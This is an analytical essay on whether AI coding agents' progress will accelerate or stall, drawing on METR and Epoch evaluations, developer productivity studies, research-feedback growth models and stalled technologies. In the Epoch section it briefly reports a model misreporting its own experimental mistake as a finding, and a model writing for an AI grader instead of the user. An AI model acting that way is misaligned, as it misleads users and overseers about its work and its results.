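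In METR's November 2026 update, models did much worse on the judgment tasks than on the others. An earlier METR investigation of agents inside AI companies had found a similar pattern. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code faster. They were significantly weaker when they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an adversary.

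Poor judgment can limit agents even when a program can measure the result exactly. In July 2026, METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test:

1. METR estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two of the most active contributors and having a model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.
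2. Each agent started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 on computing and its own operation.
3. METR checked which of the agents' improvements were real and which were random variation.
4. It then calculated the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is cheaper, and above it the person is.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 increased the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, while METR's estimate implies that people would have increased it by about 4% for $10,000. The break-even budgets ranged from zero to $3,300 across models. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were unoriginal.

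The human contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so success depended largely on finding and choosing ideas. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the contest was an especially hard test because people had already found so many improvements. Still, the newer models achieved something, unlike the older ones, which suggests that models are improving slowly at such work.

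### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own research and publishing. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate several of his tasks, and the models failed at all of them. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored the results by the criteria it would apply to an employee's work, so 100% meant Epoch would be content to hand the task over.

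In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye caution that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the jobs. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. Models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

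In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it reported those failures as an important finding about the models without checking whether its own mistake might have caused them. A test of whether the code ran would not have caught this, because the program did what the agent had set it up to do.

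Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched the level of a contractor on one, analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's capability index. This makes the index an unreliable guide to this kind of work and weakens the extrapolation that Naam criticises. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

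If the scores from the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's did not improve. The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's new model solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what its user wanted. He also finds that it is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. Reinforcement learning could cause this if it rewards getting a high grade more than understanding the request.

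Epoch's test covers only a few tasks at one organisation, most of them broader than software development. It also understates progress in one respect. In October, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score on the rest could stay flat while AI takes over more of the organisation's work.

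### Why more code may not mean more software

Productivity can stay flat for reasons that have little to do with the agents' ability. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of that time. A follow-up suggested that newer models help, but its results were unreliable, partly because developers withheld some of their work from the study.

Another difficulty, described in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), is that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer would need an hour by hand for each of four tasks, while four agents working in parallel would need two hours each. With the agents, every task takes twice as long, but the developer finishes all four in two hours instead of four. A trial that measured only the time per task would record this as a slowdown. METR is therefore considering other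 methods, such as automated analysis of the records of coding agents' work.

Later studies measured companies' and developers' output at several stages. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that developers produced 30% more code with AI, but they found no statistically significant increase in completed software. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives their results:

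| Measure | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Saved changes (commits) | +20% |
| Changes submitted for review (pull requests) | +23% |
| Time to review and accept a change | +49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days |
| Reviewers' comments per change | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |

Reviewers had 23% more changes to read, and reviews took 49% longer. If reviewers accepted or rejected changes as fast as new ones arrived, 83% more changes would have been under review at any moment. Chen and Stratton also found that AI-written code needed substantially more corrections. The study found no statistically significant increase in completed software, but this does not rule out a modest gain.

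Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. According to IT Brew, agents that edit code alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. Those figures imply that the average pull request had about five times as many lines. Some of the extra lines may have been needless duplication, but someone still had to check them.

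The researchers attributed the difference to human bottlenecks in the later stages of development. In a survey by GitLab, which sells tools for those stages, 85% of 1,528 software professionals agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it.

The effect of a bottleneck is easy to calculate. If writing code takes a share f of the time needed to deliver a change, and agents make the writing s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

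$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to deliver software, making it ten times faster speeds up delivery by only 37%, and faster writing alone can never speed up delivery by more than 43%.

Slower reviews can cancel even that gain. Suppose a change to the web shop takes ten working days: three for writing the code, three for reviewing it, and four for everything else, such as deciding what to build and checking security. If agents halve the writing time but reviews take 49% longer, the total is still about ten days. Even if the writing took no time, the total would fall only to about eight and a half days.

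Agents can shorten the other steps too, by writing code that needs fewer corrections or by reviewing one another's work, as they did in the translation of Bun. But the agents translating Bun could check their work against an existing program, while a company building something new has to decide what counts as correct.

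## Whether AI-assisted research offsets diminishing returns

AI companies use coding agents in the research that makes the next agents better. This feedback could keep progress going if better agents add research effort as fast as improvements become harder to find. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI's help was probably the main reason. It is less clear whether the faster pace will last, because a one-time boost to research looks much like a self-reinforcing one at first.

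### A simple model of the feedback

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. A standard growth model from economics shows when this would happen. Let M be the quality of a company's methods, measured so that M doubles when the same result takes half the compute, and let R be its research effort. Then

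$$\text{growth rate of } M = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{M^{\theta}}$$

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is lower, some of the extra effort duplicates work already under way. The exponent θ describes how much harder improvements are to find as methods get better.

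Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that λ is 1. Each doubling of M then lets the same chips do twice as much research. How long each later doubling takes depends on how much more research it needs than the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Progress |
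|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months | accelerates |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | holds steady |
| 3 times | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months | fades |

In the accelerating case, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that such growth requires the generation time (the time to go once around the feedback loop) to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each new model took at least three months to develop, progress could still be faster than exponential, because each round could bring a larger improvement than the last, but it could not become infinite in a finite time.

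At present AI does only part of the research, and companies keep adding staff and chips. Suppose that a 1% improvement in methods adds φ% to research effort. The strength of the feedback is then

$$f = \frac{\lambda\varphi}{\theta}$$

If f is 1 or more, progress keeps accelerating. If f is below 1, progress settles at a steady rate that is 1/(1 − f) times what the added staff and chips would produce without feedback. An f of 0.1 makes long-run progress 11% faster, and 0.5 makes it twice as fast. Even weak feedback offsets some of the diminishing returns, but progress fades if the company stops adding staff and chips.

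A fixed boost from AI, however large, speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose that growth in staff and chips doubles research effort every year, and that each doubling of M takes twice as much research as the last, so that M doubles once a year. If agents then permanently double everyone's output, progress is at first twice as fast, but M doubles only 1.6 times in the first year, 1.2 times in the second and 1.1 times in the third. The company ends up one year ahead of where it would have been, moving at its old pace. To sustain two doublings a year, the factor by which agents multiply output would have to double every year.

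### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the size of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

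The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that the company had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

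METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its researchers guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. At 80%, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

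Most of the help came from AI assisting people, not from agents doing research alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

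According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which includes a German translation of the report, METR had not expected such a marked acceleration because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute meant that some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Team members still disagreed after seeing the evidence.

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But it was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

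Outsiders cannot check the finding either, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* says the missing parts include the analysis of several bottlenecks and the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

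The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and agents have improved fastest at those. A doubling on the index therefore does not necessarily mean that their judgment about software design is improving twice as fast. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the estimate could be too low if agents take over more of the research.

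### Whether something other than feedback explains the speed

OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller change. Its internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the comparison is rough because the two figures cover overlapping periods and different versions of the index. Still, OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, and if agents doubled the pace of research wherever people used them, OpenAI's index should probably have risen faster.

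Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested the same when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend in spring 2026. He also suggested that the company might have used an unusually large amount of training compute on that model, which would bring future progress forward without raising the long-run rate. METR's finding on training compute counts against the compute explanation for the year as a whole, but not against catching up.

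New methods can also speed up progress without help from AI. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which developers introduced in late 2024, when agents could do little research. However, METR's baseline runs to October 2025 and already includes the first year of reasoning models, so the later speed-up at Anthropic needs a further explanation.

In Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and that it remains open how much of the gain came from AI. Their analysis and METR's 80% figure could both be right, although they seem to conflict. A company pays for the agents its researchers use, so the same growth can count as AI's contribution or as an increase in spending.

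Agent use at OpenAI shows how fast this spending can grow. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Twelve more months of growth at that rate would bring the figure to almost $800,000 a day. Usage growth will have to slow long before then, and unless each dollar buys much better research, the boost from it will fade as it did in the example of the one-time doubling.

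### The slowest step in research

The slowest steps in research limit how much even very capable agents can speed it up. As with software delivery, if a share u of the work can't go any faster, the total speedup can't exceed 1/u.

In a hypothetical ten-week research project, a researcher spends four weeks writing code, three weeks waiting for experiments to run, and three weeks choosing ideas, interpreting results and explaining them to colleagues. The eightfold coding speedup in the table comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that employees contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

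| Part of the project | Without AI | Coding 8 times faster | Choosing and interpreting also 2 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 weeks | 0.5 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| Running experiments | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Choosing, interpreting and explaining | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| Total | 10 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Speedup | none | 1.5 times | 2 times |

The experiments now take up 60% of the project instead of 30%. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take three weeks, for a total speedup of 3.3 times. So the researcher can double the pace once, but cannot double it again without shortening the experiments.

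Estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, are much lower than eight or twelve when they account for work other than writing code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and concluded that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every economic model he tried, though others at METR disagree. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. That is doubtful, because the amount of code GitHub developers wrote grew far faster than the number of software releases.

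OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the value of the staff by about 1.7.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* set a stricter test for such productivity claims in April 2026. Under this test, a fourfold gain would have to benefit Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely at the time.

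The slowest step in research can change. Researchers can use agents to design smaller experiments that answer the same question, and companies can buy more chips to run experiments in parallel. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August 2026, when both agent use and the supply of compute had grown, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and expects its researchers to spend more of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. If compute became the only limit, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, feedback from better agents would stop speeding up research.

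Human judgment is another slow step. OpenAI's specialists said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with agents, and one said that an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last. If agents catch up with him, they can speed up a part of research that now depends on people, which would raise the limit on the total speedup.

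### Returns to more research effort

Naam has argued in two essays that the feedback from AI-assisted research is too weak for AI progress to sustain itself. In the first, he compared OpenAI's research inputs with its output. By Naam's account, token use per researcher had grown 124-fold, while experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. On those figures, each doubling of token use came with about 7% more experiments. He tentatively estimated that the feedback was a tenth to a fifth as strong as it would need to be.

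In the model above, that corresponds to an f of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make long-run progress 11% to 25% faster. METR's figures imply a larger effect. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 1.9 times its earlier rate, progress became about 60% faster, and sustaining that gain would require an f of nearly 0.4. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if much of Anthropic's gain is temporary, for example because employees adopted agents rapidly and then stopped getting more from them.

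The 124-fold figure probably makes the returns look worse than they are, because it starts from almost nothing. The median researcher used agents only sparingly at the start of the year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human researcher's workday. If agents had contributed almost nothing before, and if an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, total effort rose about fourfold. A 1.6-fold rise in experiments would then mean each doubling of effort brought 26% more experiments, not 7%.

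The number of experiments also doesn't measure their quality. An agent that helps a researcher avoid a useless experiment improves the research but lowers the count. If compute was already limiting how many experiments researchers could run, using more tokens could not have raised that number much, however useful the agents were. OpenAI warns that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret. They are therefore better evidence that returns diminish than of how quickly they diminish.

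### Returns to agents working in parallel

Naam's second essay considers whether companies could make up for weak returns by running millions or billions of agents at once. Forecasts of runaway progress usually assume that large teams of AI researchers are very productive. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper that Naam cites, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The next table compares these assumptions with two cases of diminishing returns, in which output grows as the number of agents raised to a power below 1.

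| Assumption | Output of 100 agents, relative to one | Output of a billion agents, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Chan and colleagues, 2.6 times per doubling | 570 | 2.5 trillion |
| Eth and Davidson, 2 times per doubling | 100 | 1 billion |
| Power of 0.5 | 10 | 32,000 |
| Power of 0.1 | 1.6 | 8 |

Naam thinks real teams do worse than in most of these rows when the problem is hard. He reads the clearest experiments with larger teams as showing logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the number of agents adds the same fixed amount, or returns that flatten even sooner. He accepts that more agents can solve many separate problems faster, but finds that they do little to make harder problems solvable. He also says the data are more limited than he would like and the returns may change.

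With logarithmic returns to adding agents, progress would eventually slow even if the feedback started out strong. If each doubling of M needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, and each doubling of the number of agents adds as much output as the first group produced, successive doublings of M take about 12, 9, 9, 10, 12 and 15 months. Progress speeds up briefly and then slows, whereas with proportional returns it kept accelerating.

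OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, shows that a very large team of agents can succeed at a very hard problem. About 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of agent time in total. Naam objects that the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones contributed. A thousand agents might have found the same proof or failed to find one, and only repeated runs with teams of different sizes could settle the question.

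Naam's argument limits some kinds of AI research more than others. Fixing bugs, watching training runs and testing many small variations are largely independent tasks, so extra agents should speed them up almost in proportion to their number until all the available chips are in use. His argument applies to conceptual breakthroughs, which he expects self-sustaining progress to require.

The blogger Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, doubts that the limit matters much while individual models keep improving steadily. A company can use better methods to run more agents or to make each agent more capable, and the diminishing returns from adding agents affect only the first option. Avoiding a plateau also doesn't require runaway progress. If feedback is as weak as Naam estimates, coding agents could keep improving as long as companies kept adding staff and chips, but the agents' own research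 would not be enough to make up for it if that growth stopped.

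## Technologies that stalled and earlier predictions of an AI stall

Adding people and money has kept some technologies improving for half a century, while others stalled despite heavy investment. Airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s, and processor clock speeds have risen little since about 2005, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling long after engineers expected it to stop. A stall is hard to predict from the growth rate, because a technology close to its limit can still be growing almost exponentially. Since 2022, critics have repeatedly said that AI was stalling. They were often right about a particular method or weakness, but progress in coding continued because developers found other ways to improve the models.

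### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

An S-curve describes growth that speeds up at first and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. An epidemic, for example, spreads exponentially while almost everyone can still catch the disease, and slows as it runs out of people to infect. The most common S-curve, the logistic, follows the equation

$$y'(t) = k\left(1 - \frac{y(t)}{L}\right)y(t)$$

Here y is the growing quantity, L is its ceiling and k is its initial growth rate. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At 10% of the ceiling, the bracket is 0.9, so y still grows at 90% of its initial rate. The next table applies this to a quantity that at first doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does now.

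| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth relative to the initial rate | Doubling time at that rate | Time since reaching 1% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 3.6 months | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 4.0 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 75% | 4.8 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 50% | 7.2 months | 24 months |
| 90% | 10% | 36 months | 35 months |

The doubling time lengthens by less than two weeks during the first year, which no current measurement could detect, but growth has halved by the end of the second year.

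Real growth may not follow the logistic formula, which makes the ceiling even harder to predict. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half of its ceiling and only then slows. Even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from before the slowdown would not be enough to estimate the ceiling. Adoption of new products can follow this pattern if early buyers differ from everyone else. Progress in coding agents could too, if the tasks they have mastered differ in kind from those that remain.

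Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point, where growth begins to slow, too close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases arrived, the estimated turning point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the real one came. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, explains that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse.

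The demographer Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to American censuses from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population could never exceed 197 million. It passed that figure in the 1960s and reached 331 million in 2020. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) shows that a demographer in 1924 could have predicted the 2020 population to within 4% by using an exponential with one modified parameter, though nobody then could have known that this was the right formula.

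The same forecasting method can also be right about one place and wrong about another. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, although shale oil later raised it to new records. World production kept rising well past his dates.

### An S-curve fitted to coding agents

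Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. It fitted the data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. They presented the logistic curve as a plausible alternative and accepted that exponential growth could also plausibly continue.

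A logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. METR had measured OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 1 hour 32 minutes and GPT-5, from August, at 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling must have been roughly three and a half to four hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours in December 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the forecast first among examples of people predicting too early that an S-curve would level off.

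The close fit was misleading because it measured errors in working time instead of in doublings, so the few models with the longest horizons determined almost the whole curve. Missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon entirely would have added less to the total error than being 5% off for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two error figures are not directly comparable, because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon.

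Their second model, which is more informative, treats a model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for its base abilities and one for reasoning. When two quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates add up, so one can keep the total growing while the other flattens. Ge and colleagues estimated that base abilities passed their turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They concluded that exponential progress would end unless new breakthroughs arrived.

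More than five months after that second date, Kinniment and colleagues still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, perhaps because pretraining had begun to improve again.

Epoch AI found its evidence of acceleration with a fairer test, which measured how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Even this test can reveal a ceiling only after growth has begun to slow. METR doesn't fit a logistic trend to its time horizons, because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

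### Four technologies that stalled

**Airliner speed.** The propeller-driven DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 km/h. The Boeing 707 jet followed in 1958 and cruised at about 900 km/h, so speed had doubled roughly every 15 years. Had that rate continued, airliners would now cruise at about 20,000 km/h, but the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, is no faster than the 707.

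Airliner speed stalled well below what engineers could achieve. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form around an aircraft and drag rises steeply, so flying faster takes much more fuel. Concorde carried passengers at about 2,150 km/h from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. Its sonic boom was so loud that it could reach full speed only over the sea, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Military aircraft went faster. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as a series of S-curves, one for each generation of engine, that ended at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation.

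**Processor clock speed** is the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. Intel's Pentium ran at 66 million steps a second (66 MHz) in 1993, and its Pentium 4 reached 3,800 MHz in 2004, so speeds doubled about every two years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6,200 MHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times as fast as the Pentium 4.

Heat stopped the growth. The power that a switching transistor uses is approximately proportional to

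$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In each generation, engineers made transistors about 30% smaller in each direction, which lowered the capacitance by 30%. They also cut the voltage by 30% and raised the clock speed by about 40%. Each transistor then used half as much power and took up half as much area, so the chip produced no more heat per square millimetre.

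By about 2005, engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current. At the same voltage, this shrinking and faster clock doubled the heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Total computing power kept growing, but programs that could not divide their work among the cores gained much less.

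**Speech recognition.** In the 2000s, the best systems used Gaussian mixtures to match sounds and hidden Markov models to put them in sequence. Researchers added more data and refinements, but accuracy on ordinary telephone conversations improved slowly. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network. On one set of telephone calls, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Five years later, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on a related test, about the same as that of professional transcribers.

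In 2009, a researcher could have correctly judged that the established method of speech recognition was close to its limit and still been wrong to expect accuracy to stop improving, because neural networks later replaced that method. Researchers had tried neural networks on speech in the late 1980s, but they needed faster processors and more data before the networks could outperform the older method.

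**Self-driving cars.** Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, but none had by then. Cars could already handle ordinary traffic, but they also had to handle very rare situations. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign, so the human driver had to take over.

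Rare failures are also slow to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet had no fatal crashes, it would need

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

to show this with 95% confidence. Twenty appears in the formula because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-twenty chance of covering that distance without a death.

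Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering the public rides without a safety driver in Phoenix in 2020. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. By February 2026, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The rare failures had delayed self-driving cars by years without stopping them, though Waymo's cars still operated only in chosen areas.

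### Trends that outlasted predictions of their end

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. Between those two chips, the number of transistors doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. About a quarter of the doublings came from larger chips. The rest came from greater transistor density, which doubled about every 2.7 years.

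Engineers have repeatedly expected Moore's law to end. In the early 1980s, many thought that manufacturers could not use light to print details much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. In 1999, Intel's Paul Packan warned in *Science* that the industry was approaching limits it did not know how to overcome. Manufacturers got past these limits by using shorter wavelengths of light, new materials and differently shaped transistors. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says that Moore's law held for more than 50 years, while Marcus wrote in 2022 that it had arguably begun to slow a decade earlier.

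Keeping chip density doubling at a steady pace took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the study, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by about 6.8% a year, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep up the pace.

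An 18-fold increase over some 21 doublings means that each doubling needed about 15% more research than the last. These diminishing returns were mild enough that a growing industry could fund the extra research for decades. AI developers have sustained their progress by multiplying training compute about 3.3-fold a year, which they can't continue for nearly as long. Transistor density therefore shows that a trend can survive diminishing returns while its inputs grow, but it is less reassuring about AI, whose inputs are growing unusually fast.

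Other trends also lasted longer than forecasters expected. Astral Codex Ten describes how the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar power growth to flatten. The forecasters were probably right that these trends could not last forever, but they had no good way to tell when they would end.

### How well technology trends extrapolate

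Individual examples can support either side, so researchers have tested forecasting rules on many technologies at once. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues used past data on the costs of 62 technologies to see which formulas would have best predicted later costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A formula in which cost falls exponentially over time was almost as accurate.

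The two rules give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too. When production slows, Wright's law predicts slower progress than the other rule does. For coding agents, this suggests that extrapolating the trend in time horizons gives a reasonable forecast only while compute and spending keep growing.

Farmer and François Lafond estimated in 2016 how quickly such forecasts become unreliable. They treated progress as a steady trend disturbed by random changes that do not cancel out. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error grows as

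$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of years of past data. With five years of data, the typical error of a five-year forecast is 2.9 times that of a one-year forecast. The model does not include a ceiling, so real errors can be larger if a technology is about to reach one.

For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. In the version used there, the chance that a trend of age T ends within the next t years is

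$$P = \frac{t}{T + t}$$

By this count, the AI trend had lasted about seven years, so the chance that it would end within two more was 2/9, or 22%. But the result depends on when the trend began. The recent, faster growth in time horizons dates only from early 2024, which would raise the chance to about 40%. This rule is a starting point at best, because it ignores what people know about how coding agents improve.

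### Earlier predictions that AI would stall

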